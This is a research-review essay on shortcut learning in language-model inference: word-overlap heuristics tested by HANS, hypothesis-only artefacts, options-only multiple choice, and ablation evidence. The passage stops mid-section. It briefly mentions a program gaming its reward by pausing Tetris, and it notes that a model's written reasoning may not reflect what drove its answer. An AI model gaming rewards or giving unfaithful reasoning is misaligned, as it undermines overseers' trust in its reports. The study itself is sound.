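# Shortcuts in language models' inference and what they show about humanlike concepts

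## Inference tasks, shortcuts and what it would mean to have a concept

In research on language models, a shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a surface regularity of the text. It gives the right answer on ordinary examples but fails when the regularity doesn't match the meaning. For example, a model might judge that one sentence follows from another whenever they share most of their words, or answer "contradiction" whenever the word "not" appears. Researchers have documented such rules since the late 2010s, but it is less clear what they show about the models. A model that uses a shortcut may have no concept of one sentence following from another, or it may have the concept and still sometimes answer from the regularity.

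The difference between having a concept and using a shortcut matters to alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend. One hope for safe AI is that a model that learns from human writing will acquire human concepts, such as harm and honesty, which developers could then rely on instead of spelling out every rule. If the model has learned only a shortcut that agrees with the concept on familiar cases, the shortcut may not agree with it on unfamiliar ones.

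### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Tokens are words or pieces of words. The network represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates through a series of layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's, and MLPs transform the information at each position. The final layer outputs the probabilities for the next token.

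In pretraining, the long first stage of training, developers run the network over an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. This objective barely constrains how the network reaches its predictions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) gives the example of the phrase "The best pet is a". A network could continue it using a tally of how often "dog" and "cat" follow those words, or using some internal representation of pets, and both methods can lower the prediction error.

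Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples for a particular job. Much of the early work on shortcuts used BERT, a 2018 Google model that learned by filling in masked words. Researchers then fine-tuned it on hundreds of thousands of labelled sentence pairs. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on requests paired with good responses, and it turns a network that continues text into one that does what a user asks. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, a survey by Song, Li and colleagues (2024), traces some shortcuts to word frequencies in the pretraining data and others to accidental patterns in the instructions, though there is still little research on the instructions.

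A model can also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Researchers first prompted this by putting a few examples with written-out reasoning before the question, and later found that adding "Let's think step by step" could also work. Reasoning models are trained further to write long chains of thought by default. The written steps matter for shortcuts because each token the model writes becomes input to its next prediction. A model that reasons at length therefore has written intermediate results to work from, unlike one that must reply in a single word.

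### Natural language inference

Much of the evidence on shortcuts comes from natural language inference (NLI). The system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to say whether the premise entails the hypothesis (if the premise is true, so is the hypothesis), contradicts it, or leaves it open. The label for the open case is "neutral". These examples come from McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*:

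- Entailment: "The judge was paid by the actor." / "The actor paid the judge."
- Contradiction: "I don't care." / "I care."
- Neutral: "The doctors visited the lawyer." / "The lawyer visited the doctors." The lawyer may or may not have returned the visit.

The border between contradiction and neutral is blurry. If the judge helped the actor, the actor may also have helped the judge, but someone who mentions only the judge's help suggests that the actor gave none in return. For this reason, McCoy and colleagues merged the two labels into "non-entailment" in their test items. With two labels, a system that guesses is right half the time, which is the baseline for many scores in this field.

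Syllogisms pose a stricter version of the question. A syllogism has two premises and a conclusion, and it is valid if its structure alone makes the conclusion follow from the premises. "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; therefore some dogs are cats" is valid, although its conclusion is false.

### Rules that pass the ordinary test

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definition of a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. As an illustration, the researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left and every moon at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers broke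 the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to random guessing, because it had learned where the objects were and nothing useful about their shapes.

At least three rules fitted the training pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count the white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the pictures showed that shape was the feature that mattered. Testing a network on more pictures of the same kind cannot reveal which rule it uses, because all three rules give the same answers. Researchers can instead use a diagnostic set, which consists of items on which a suspected shortcut and the correct rule give different answers. Each set tests for only one suspected shortcut, so pictures with random sizes would reveal a network that counts pixels but not one that goes by position.

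A model may likewise label the judge and actor pair above "entailment" only because every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. If we change the premise to "The actor was paid by the judge", every word of the hypothesis still occurs in it, so the shortcut still gives "entailment", but that answer is now wrong. McCoy and colleagues built their HANS test set from pairs like this one. A model that uses the shortcut gets nearly all such items wrong, so it does worse than a model that guesses. Accuracy far below chance is therefore much more informative than accuracy at chance, because it suggests that the model is following a particular wrong rule.

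A chain of thought can also follow a shortcut. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) includes a reply from Gemini-Pro, an early Google model, to the premise "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" and the hypothesis "The professor recommended the bankers". The model wrote a numbered analysis, described the two statements as syntactically identical, and answered "entailment". That is wrong, because the manager made the recommendation. One reply from an old model doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that visible steps don't guarantee the model has worked out who did what.

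Other names for shortcuts include heuristics, spurious correlations and the Clever Hans effect. The term as used here excludes gaming a reward in training, as when a program paused Tetris to avoid losing, though Geirhos and colleagues treat that as a related problem.

### Three marks of a humanlike concept

Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for smell. A high score shows that some rule fits the test, but other evidence is needed to show that people use the same rule. Experiments can look for three signs of a humanlike concept in a language model.

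**The concept applies to the right cases, across wordings.** Beckmann and Queloz describe a pattern of activations that researchers at Anthropic found in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. The pattern appeared when a text named the Golden Gate Bridge, when it mentioned "the colored bridge in SF", when the text was in another language, and when the input was a photograph. A pattern for bridges or famous landmarks in general could do the same, so the researchers also checked what else activated it, and found that it reached full strength only for this bridge. A concept of entailment would have to pass both checks. The model's judgment should stay the same under a paraphrase that keeps the meaning, and change when a small edit alters it.

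**The concept drives the answer.** To find out what a network encodes, researchers often train a probe, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes as a lightweight classifier that predicts some property from the network's activations. A linear probe learns weights w and an offset b from labelled examples, computes a score w·x + b from the activations x, and predicts that the property is present if the score is positive. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) explains that a successful probe can mislead in two ways. The network may encode the information without it affecting what the model does. Or the probe itself may have learned to predict the property from surface patterns, which researchers check by measuring how much better it does on the real task than on a control task.

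Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, offers a more exact standard. An internal state R represents a feature z if R carries information about z, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to z, and R plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. "Information" here means mutual information, I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R|z), the amount by which knowing z reduces uncertainty about R. Carrying information about something is not enough to represent it. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but nobody's route through the city depends on the ink, so the map does not represent it. Yetman leaves open whether representations in this sense amount to concepts, so the four conditions are a minimum standard for having a concept.

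To test whether an internal state affects a model's behaviour, researchers change the state and observe what the model does. The clearest case Beckmann and Queloz discuss is Othello-GPT, a small network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Probes could recover the state of all 64 squares from its activations. When researchers altered the activations so that a disc changed colour, the network produced moves that were legal on the altered board but illegal on the real one.

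**The concept's errors resemble human errors.** Making mistakes with a concept doesn't by itself show that a model lacks it, since on most philosophical accounts concepts can be misapplied, and people often misapply theirs. The kind of mistake is better evidence. People tend to accept an invalid syllogism if its conclusion is believable, and Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, found the same tendency in models from the Qwen and Gemma families. Results on negation suggest a difference from people. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked recent models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Depending on the model, they repeated between 37% and 71% of the answers that had been correct for the question without "not", including "Madrid". Models did this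 more often when they were more confident of the original answer. On the accounts of human processing that Yoon and colleagues cite, people first retrieve the original answer and use it to decide what to exclude, so firmer knowledge should help them.

Making errors like people's is the weakest of these signs. Two systems can make the same mistake for different reasons, and a system could have a good concept and still err in ways no person does. Similar errors are mainly relevant to whether a concept is humanlike.

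### Four readings of a shortcut

Suppose that a model fails a diagnostic set in the way a shortcut predicts. At least four accounts of its insides fit that result. (Whether failing the test means lacking the capacity at all is the old distinction between performance and competence.)

On the *replacement* reading, the model uses a shortcut in place of a concept it lacks. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of BERT, which did better than chance on a set of arguments by detecting words such as "not", but dropped to chance once other researchers removed such giveaways from the data.

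On the *competition* reading, the shortcut and the correct rule are separate mechanisms in one network, and the shortcut sometimes determines the answer. On the *entanglement* reading, the model represents two concepts, such as validity and plausibility, without separating them. On the *building-on* reading, the network computes the general rule from the shortcut's outputs, as a person might first notice which words two sentences share and then check who did what to whom.

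Two kinds of experiment can tell these apart. Researchers can rewrite the test items so that the cue, the surface feature on which the shortcut depends, no longer points to any answer. Or they can ablate (switch off) the part of the network that carries the shortcut, for instance by replacing its output with its average output.

| Reading | If the cue is removed | If the responsible part is ablated |
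|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Accuracy falls to guessing | Accuracy falls to guessing, and no better rule takes over |
| Competition | Accuracy holds or improves | Accuracy rises above chance on items where shortcut and rule disagree |
| Entanglement | The bias fades and the correct rule shows more clearly | Both judgments suffer, because they share the part |
| Building-on | The general rule loses some of its input and falters | Accuracy collapses on items where shortcut and rule disagree |

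Ablation most sharply distinguishes a shortcut that competes with a general rule from one that the rule builds on, since removing the shortcut should raise accuracy in the first case and lower it in the second. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts such as "An animal that cannot fly is a" and compared the scores of a right and a wrong continuation. Llama-3.1-8B preferred the right one in 50.5% of cases. Switching off attention in its later layers raised this to 67.8%, so the network had contained a better rule than its answers suggested. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) found the reverse in BERT. They switched off three attention heads from a group that they associate with simple features such as repeated words. Accuracy fell only from 83.3% to 80.4% on ordinary NLI items, but from 86.7% to 3.6% on pairs that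 swap subject and object ("The doctor advised the president" / "The president advised the doctor"). The general rule therefore depended on heads that had looked like the shortcut.

Entanglement requires a different intervention because there is no separate part to remove. To find a direction for validity, Bertolazzi and colleagues took a model's average activations for arguments it judged valid and subtracted the average for those it judged invalid. They found a direction for plausibility in the same way. The two directions were similar, and pushing the activations along the plausibility direction could change whether the model judged an argument valid. An adjustment that separated the two tasks cut one Qwen model's bias by about four fifths and slightly raised its accuracy.

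An ablation that raises a model's score on a diagnostic set from 5% to 50% may have done no more than remove a shortcut, because guessing between two possible answers also yields 50%. Only a rise above 50% supports competition. Zhou and colleagues' result meets this standard, even though they report the best figure over all the layers at which they could have started the ablation. All six of their models improved, by 8 to 21 percentage points.

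A model may also rely on a concept in some cases and on shortcuts in others. Othello-GPT has a representation of the board that it uses to choose its moves, but it seems to rely less on that representation towards the end of a game. The researchers who noticed this suspect that simpler rules become good enough once few empty squares are left.

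## Word overlap and sentence structure

The pairs about the judge and the actor come from research on the word-overlap shortcut. Most of this research dates from 2019 to 2021, when developers usually built an inference system by training or fine-tuning a network on one large set of labelled pairs. The results therefore describe BERT and its contemporaries, and later models do better on the same tests. But researchers could read all of the labelled data, retrain the networks with little compute, and compare the networks' errors with people's, so the origin of this shortcut is unusually easy to trace.

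### Three nested heuristics

McCoy and colleagues suspected that models were picking up three related rules, which they called heuristics. Each gives the wrong answer on some pairs:

| Heuristic | What the premise supposedly entails | A pair on which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any hypothesis made up of the premise's words | "The doctor was paid by the actor." / "The doctor paid the actor." |
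| Subsequence | Any unbroken stretch of the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced." / "The actor danced." |
| Constituent | Any complete phrase or clause in the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." / "The artist slept." |

The constituent heuristic is a special case of the subsequence heuristic, because a complete clause in the premise is always an unbroken stretch of words. The subsequence heuristic is in turn a special case of the lexical overlap heuristic, because an unbroken stretch of the premise contains only words from the premise.

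The narrower rules require more knowledge of grammar. A model can apply the lexical overlap heuristic with only a list of the premise's words, but to apply the constituent heuristic it must know where phrases begin and end. In the second pair, "the actor danced" is an unbroken stretch of the premise but not a clause, because "near the actor" modifies "the doctor". A model that used only the constituent heuristic would have no reason to accept that pair.

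### Why the training data rewards overlap

The models in this research were trained on MNLI, which has 392,702 training pairs drawn from several genres of English. Crowdworkers read a premise and wrote hypotheses to fit the labels. An easy way to write an entailed hypothesis is to reuse the premise's words, and Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* that many workers did so.

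McCoy and colleagues counted the training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. Of these, 2,158 were labeled "entailment" and 261 were not, so a model that always answered "entailment" for such pairs would be right 89% of the time. The subsequence heuristic was right for 1,274 pairs and wrong for 72, and the constituent heuristic was right for 1,004 and wrong for 58.

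Even the 261 exceptions do little to make a model learn grammar. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" / "I care". A model can get these right with a second shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever only the premise has a negation. That leaves 128 pairs, about one in every 3,000 training examples, such as "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" / "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency". Training lowers the average error over all the examples, and getting all 128 wrong barely raises that average.

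Only 0.6% of MNLI pairs overlap completely, but partial overlap also helps predict the label. In *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference*, Asael, Ziegler and Belinkov (2021) masked every word that the premise and hypothesis did not share and trained a classifier on what was left. The classifier chose the right label for 56% of MNLI pairs, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three labels. Some of that gain may come from the number and position of the masked words. Still, a system shouldn't be able to do this well without seeing how the sentences differ.

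### The HANS test

McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) from 30 sentence templates, ten for each heuristic. Each heuristic gives the right answer on five of its ten templates and the wrong answer on the rest. A program filled each template with different words to make 1,000 items, for a total of 30,000.

The researchers also prevented models from getting the answer in some other ways. They chose nouns and verbs that stay plausible when the subject and object are swapped, so that a model couldn't reject a hypothesis like "The book read the student" for being absurd. Where an item depended on the grammar of a particular verb, they used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI in each relevant construction. Items for one heuristic never fell under a narrower one, so the researchers could score the three heuristics separately.

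The correct label is "entailment" for exactly half of the 30,000 items. A system that always answers "entailment" therefore gets every item right in one half and every item wrong in the other, scoring 50% overall. Someone tossing a coin would also score about 50% overall, but would score about 50% on each half. The two halves have to be reported separately to tell these cases apart.

The researchers tested four models that represent sentences in different ways. DA matches words between the sentences and has no information about their order. ESIM reads words in sequence, and SPINN receives a diagram of each sentence's grammatical structure. BERT was the only one with large-scale pretraining. The scores are percentages:

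| Model | MNLI test set | HANS, "entailment" correct | Overlap misleads | Subsequence misleads | Constituent misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 97–100 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98–100 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 93–96 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95–99 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

BERT answered "entailment" for nearly every example in HANS. It scored 97% on the half where that answer was correct and 12% on the half where it was wrong. Its overall score of about 55% doesn't reveal this pattern, because random guessing would score about the same.

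BERT got half of the items right when the hypothesis was the clause after "unless", as in "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" / "The senators ran", but none when it was the main clause, as in "Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned" / "The doctors resigned". It had apparently learned that "unless" casts doubt on the clause that follows it, but not that it also makes the main clause conditional.

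The most surprising score was 0% on subject-object swaps, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators". Yoav Goldberg had found that the same version of BERT did well on subject-verb agreement, which requires a model to find the subject before choosing between "is" and "are". McCoy and colleagues thought it unlikely that fine-tuning on MNLI, which is tiny compared with BERT's pretraining text, had erased this ability. BERT probably still had information about which noun was the subject but didn't use it.

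HANS items are also unlike anything in MNLI. Asael and colleagues observe that the sentences in an MNLI pair often have 20 or 30 tokens and share only one or two, whereas HANS sentences are short and share nearly all of them. A model may have learned that more overlap makes entailment more likely, then applied this to pairs with far more overlap than it saw in training. Unfamiliarity alone would not explain the results, because a model that was merely confused should make errors in both directions.

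### How people read the same sentences

HANS is hard for people too. Three linguists who took a sample of it averaged 97%, but 95 crowdworkers averaged only 76%, compared with 92% for crowdworkers on MNLI in earlier research. The crowdworkers got 75% of the "entailment" items right and 77% of the others, so McCoy and colleagues concluded that the overlap heuristics were unlikely to have caused the human errors.

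This comparison somewhat overstates how well people do, because the human baseline includes only fairly careful readers. The researchers recruited 200 crowdworkers and excluded the 105 who missed any of ten easy control items. Those 105 spent less than half as long on each item as the rest, and hurried readers may be the most likely to use a shortcut.

Psychologists already knew that even attentive readers misunderstand certain sentences. In *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger*, Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues (2001) showed students "While Bill hunted the deer ran into the woods" and asked whether Bill hunted the deer. This is a garden-path sentence, one that leads readers to misread its structure. Most readers first take "the deer" as what Bill hunted, then reach "ran" and have to make the deer its subject. The sentence doesn't specify what Bill was hunting, so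 the researchers counted "yes" as an error.

When students read such sentences at their own pace, they answered "yes" 29% of the time. This rose to 44% when a description of the deer ("that was brown and graceful") delayed the correction. In control sentences, where Bill hunted "the pheasant", the figures were 11% and 16%. The students were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. With similar sentences, they answered about 88% of questions on the main clause correctly, so they had usually worked out that the deer ran but had not given up the idea that Bill was hunting it.

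HANS has items of this kind, such as "Before the actors presented the doctors arrived" / "The actors presented the doctors", and BERT got 10% of them right. It's tempting to conclude that people and BERT share the subsequence heuristic, since "Bill hunted the deer" is also an unbroken stretch of its sentence. But that stretch stays the same whatever comes after it, and people's answers did not. When the short sentence ended with the deer pacing in a zoo, where hunting is implausible, "yes" answers fell to 11%, the same as for the controls. (McCoy and colleagues' example of a human misreading, about Jerry and a violin that "gathered dust in the attic", belongs to this low-error group.)

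Lexical overlap doesn't explain the human errors either. Some verbs, such as "dressed", describe doing something to oneself when they have no object. In a small experiment with 16 students, Christianson and colleagues used sentences like "While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed", with a longer description of the baby. Students wrongly answered that Anna dressed the baby 66% of the time. When the clauses were in the opposite order, so that the baby spit up "while Anna dressed", they made this error 13% of the time. The words were identical, so lexical overlap predicts the same answer for both orders. The students' errors depended on the structure they had built as they read.

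Fernanda Ferreira proposed that listeners often assume that the first noun in a sentence names the doer and the second names the one acted on. This would explain why people sometimes take the passive sentence "The dog was bitten by the man" to mean that the dog bit the man. In *Effects of Plausibility on Structural Priming*, Christianson, Luke and Ferreira (2010) again found that people misread implausible passives, such as "The angler was caught by the fish", more often than plausible ones.

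BERT also failed on passives, scoring 0% on items like "The senators were helped by the managers" / "The senators helped the managers", as Ferreira's rule would predict. But a reader following that rule would also reject "The authors were supported by the tourists" / "The tourists supported the authors", and BERT accepted every such pair. Lexical overlap predicts that BERT would accept both kinds. BERT's mistakes on passives therefore look like people's but probably have a different cause.

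According to the "good-enough" processing view of Ferreira and her colleagues, people often leave ambiguities unresolved, rely on rules of thumb, and analyse a sentence closely only if the task requires it. Frances (2024), in *Good enough processing*, reviewed 21 experimental studies that tested these claims in healthy adults and found mixed support. In one study, German listeners made errors when asked who did what in a sentence, but none when judging whether the same sentence was plausible. They could hardly have judged its plausibility without knowing who did what, so they probably made some of the errors while answering the question, after they had understood the sentence.

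Explanations of garden-path errors have moved in the same direction. According to *Error-Driven Retrieval in Agreement Attraction Rarely Leads to Misinterpretation*, more recent research suggests readers do rebuild the correct structure but fail to suppress their first interpretation. If so, human misreading resembles model errors as the competition account describes them.

### Teaching the models to ignore overlap

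To see whether better data would help, McCoy and colleagues retrained all four models on MNLI plus 30,000 new HANS-style items, which made the training set about 8% larger. BERT and ESIM then scored 99% or 100% on every part of HANS. DA still got only 26% of the misleading lexical overlap items right. It has no information about word order, so no amount of data could teach it to distinguish a sentence from the same sentence with its subject and object swapped.

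The improved models might have memorized the 30 templates, so the researchers retrained them five more times, each time leaving out six templates and testing on those. BERT often passed these tests, scoring 100% on subject-object swaps without having seen any of the added swap items. Its accuracy on one kind of misleading relative clause rose from 18% to 84%.

Retraining clearly failed on passives. In one run, all the passives in the added data were valid, and BERT accepted all the invalid ones in the test. In another, the added passives were all invalid, and BERT rejected all the valid ones, which it had got right before retraining. In both runs it seems to have learned to give every passive premise the same label, so the extra data had replaced one shortcut with another.

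Retraining also helped on a separate set of comparisons that used different words, such as whether a cat is nastier than a dog. On the items where overlap misleads, BERT improved from 28% to 73% on short sentences but only from 26% to 33% on long ones. Most HANS sentences are short, so part of what BERT learned was probably tied to length.

Min and colleagues then tested two explanations of BERT's failure by asking how little extra data would be enough to correct it. The "missed connection" hypothesis is that pretrained BERT represents the relevant grammar, but MNLI contains too few examples showing that grammar matters for inference. If so, a few examples of one construction should improve performance on others as well. The "representational inadequacy" hypothesis is that BERT lacks some of the grammar, in which case it should need many examples of each construction.

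The researchers took sentences from MNLI and swapped the subject and object, turning "The carriage made a lot of noise" into "A lot of noise made the carriage". They paired each original with its swapped version and labelled the pair as non-entailment. Adding 1,215 of these pairs to the training data raised BERT's accuracy on items with misleading word overlap from 28% to 73%, while its MNLI score stayed at 84%. Adding just 405 pairs was enough for a perfect score on HANS's own subject-object swaps.

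Accuracy also improved on constructions that were not in the new data, rising from 33% to 83% on misleading relative clauses and from 41% to 89% on misleading prepositional phrases. Pairs of randomly shuffled sentences with random labels had no such effect, so BERT needed examples in which word order changed the meaning. However, the retrained models also rejected more of the pairs for which overlap gives the right answer.

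These results favour a missed connection for most constructions. Passives were again the exception, at 13% after training on swaps and 1% after training on passives made from MNLI sentences. Min and colleagues suggest that BERT's pretraining may not have given it a strong representation of the passive. But BERT got both valid and invalid passives right when the full HANS-like data contained both, so it can learn the distinction. It remains unclear whether BERT had any of this knowledge before fine-tuning.

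### The same training, a hundred times

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in the seed, a number that controls the random choices in fine-tuning. Here it set the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier that chooses the label from BERT's output.

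The 100 models had similar accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs, between 83.6% and 84.8%. On misleading lexical overlap items, their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% and averaged 28%. On subject-object swaps, it ranged from 0% to 66%. Passives were the only kind of lexical overlap item on which all the models did badly, with none scoring above 4%.

The 0% for swaps in the original HANS test was therefore one outcome among many, and the 100 models averaged 19%. A single fine-tuned model is weak evidence about what BERT can or can't learn. The models that did best on swaps had the same pretraining and the same labelled pairs as the ones that got every swap wrong, and nobody could have distinguished them by their ordinary MNLI scores.

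McCoy, Min and Linzen think that many settings of the weights fit MNLI about equally well, so which one training reaches depends on chance. They contrast this with people, who arrive at similar grammars although they hear different sentences as children. As remedies, they propose networks with a stronger built-in preference for structural rules, or training data that covers more constructions.

### Was the model or the data at fault?

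Some evidence suggests that the models' designs contribute to their errors. SPINN was trained on the same MNLI pairs as DA and ESIM but did better where the subsequence and constituent heuristics mislead. MNLI must therefore contain some evidence against these heuristics, and a network that receives grammatical structure can make more use of it. DA's design also prevents it from representing word order.

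For BERT, the training data looks like the larger cause. A few hundred swapped sentences improved its handling of several other constructions, but so few examples could hardly have taught it English grammar. BERT more likely already represented much of the relevant grammar, and training on MNLI did little to encourage its use. The spread across seeds fits this explanation, because when labels barely distinguish two rules, which one the model learns depends largely on chance. BERT itself may still represent passives poorly.

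This makes the simplest version of the replacement reading unlikely for most constructions. On that version, BERT relied on overlap because it had no representation of who did what to whom. But retraining can't show whether the original fine-tuned model also contained a working inference rule that overlap was overriding. The extra examples may have strengthened an existing rule or created a new one, and the scores would look the same either way.

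## Answering from part of the question

A model has to compare the premise with the hypothesis to use the word-overlap shortcut, but other shortcuts need only one of the two. Whether the hypothesis follows from the premise should depend on both, yet in many inference datasets the hypothesis alone gives a good deal of information about the label.

### How crowdworkers give away the label

SNLI, a dataset of 570,000 sentence pairs, was the model for MNLI. Its makers showed crowdworkers a photo caption and asked for three hypotheses: one definitely true (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one definitely false (contradiction). *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) describes the habits this request produced. For the caption "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock", the entailed hypothesis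 was vaguer than the caption ("at least three people"), the neutral one added a purpose ("to help provide for her family"), and the contradiction added a negation ("is not taking money").

Researchers call such patterns annotation artefacts. Each hypothesis is fine on its own, but over thousands of them the writers' habits tie certain words to certain labels. "Nobody", "no" and "never" are signs of contradiction, and so is "sleeping", because it contradicts almost any activity in a photo. "Cat" is another, probably because many of the photos show dogs. The instructions may have added to the problem. Their example of an entailed hypothesis was "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" both became signs of entailment.

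Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier, which only counts words and word pairs, on the hypotheses without their premises. It chose the right label for 67.0% of SNLI items, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MNLI's two test sets it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label. Also in 2018, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues got similar results with a neural network in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, scoring 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MNLI. Their network did better than always choosing the most common label on six of the ten datasets they tried.

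They scored each word w by the share of its occurrences that carry a given label l:

p(l|w) = count(w, l) / count(w)

"Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in a contradiction, so it scored 1. "Sleeping" occurred 108 times and scored 0.88. Even the most predictive words are fairly rare, so the classifiers must have combined many small cues.

Some hypothesis-only success comes from general knowledge, which is a more legitimate source. In one of the ten datasets, the task is to judge whether things mentioned in a sentence were sentient. The classifier of Poliak and colleagues correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected the same statement about a campaign. Anyone who knows what experts and campaigns are can judge both statements without the premise.

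Gururangan and colleagues then split the test items into "easy" ones, which their classifier had got right, and "hard" ones, which it had got wrong. Three leading models of the time, all given the premise, scored 92–93% on SNLI's easy items and 69–73% on its hard ones. The researchers concluded that the models relied heavily on artefacts. But a model that used only the classifier's rule would have got every hard item wrong, so these models must also have used some information from the premise.

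Having language models write the hypotheses doesn't solve the problem. For *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting (2024) recreated part of SNLI with GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral 7B. BERT classifiers that saw only the hypotheses reached 86–96% accuracy. The cues also resemble those in crowdworkers' hypotheses. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a BERT classifier trained on crowdworkers' hypotheses was more accurate on GPT-4's hypotheses (88%) than on new ones by crowdworkers (72%).

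### An argument test that the answers gave away

*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) reports the BERT result that Geirhos and colleagues cite as shortcut learning. Each test item has a claim, a reason and two candidate warrants, which are unstated assumptions that would connect the reason to a conclusion. For example, the claim might be that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. BERT's best run scored 77%, close to the 80% that people without training scored.

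In 64% of items, only one of the two warrants contained "not", and that warrant was correct 61% of the time. A model that picked it whenever possible and guessed otherwise would score about 57% (0.64 × 61% + 0.36 × 50%). This cue can't explain BERT's result by itself, especially since the warrant with "not" was correct only 52% of the time in the test portion. But there were other cues, including "is", "do" and "are", and BERT reached 71% when given only the two warrants.

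To cancel the cues, Niven and Kao added a copy of each item with the claim negated. If the claim is that Google is a harmful monopoly, the other warrant becomes the right one. Any rule that uses only the warrants therefore gets exactly one item of each pair right. BERT's best score fell to 53% and its average to 50%.

Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. Their result fits the replacement reading better than any other result on these cues, since no better rule appeared once the cues stopped working. But the result is narrow, because the training set had only 1,210 items and BERT failed to learn even those in 5 of 20 runs. BERT might have learned more from a larger or cleaner dataset.

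### Multiple choice without the question

Fine-tuning gives a model thousands of chances to learn a dataset's quirks. Later models, which answer from a prompt with a few examples or none, can still do better than chance when part of the question is missing. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four models the options of multiple-choice questions without the questions. The models did better than always giving the most common answer would in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Llama-2 scored 58.5% on HellaSwag, where guessing among the four options gives 25%. People wrote HellaSwag's right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have helped.

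The researchers tested three explanations:

- **Memorised answers.** They showed the question with four identical or blank options, so that only a model that remembered the answer's letter could succeed. Scores stayed at or barely above the baseline.
- **Preferences for particular options.** They asked about each option separately. On two of the three benchmarks this worked less well than showing all four, so the models were probably comparing options, as when one number is even and the rest are odd.
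- **Guessing the question.** They had the models write a question to fit the options and then answer it. This worked about as well as answering from the options directly. In 43 cases where Llama-2 wrote an answerable question and chose the right option, 42% of its questions matched the original in meaning.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, repeated the test with 12 newer models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. All scored well above chance when they saw only the answer options, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Reasoning before answering raised options-only accuracy in 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, and it raised accuracy in more of them when the models also saw the question. Longer reasoning added little.

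The models' written reasoning suggests how they chose answers without seeing the question. Some of it was shallow, as when a model picked 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to work out the missing question. When they tried to work out the question on ARC, their guess matched the original 83% of the time if they answered correctly and 9% if they answered wrongly. Shallow cues were more common in wrong answers than in right ones. A model's written reasoning may not reflect what determined its answer, and Balepur, Desai and Rudinger treat it as tentative evidence. But reconstructing a missing question takes more than shallow cues, so a high options-only score doesn't by itself show that a model used a shortcut.

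Newer benchmarks have the same weakness. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports 51% on MMMU-Pro, a test about images with ten options per question, without either the image or the question. (The order of the options can also affect answers, but that is a separate bias.)

### Deleting the nouns

Researchers can also delete words throughout an item, such as all its nouns, so that "The actor paid the judge" becomes "The paid the". In earlier experiments of this kind, people found many of the damaged items difficult or impossible to label, but fine-tuned models kept much of their accuracy. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) removed whole word classes from the premise and the hypothesis to find out whether this also holds for eight large language models, and why.

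Models start from different scores, so the researchers report the share of above-chance performance that survives:

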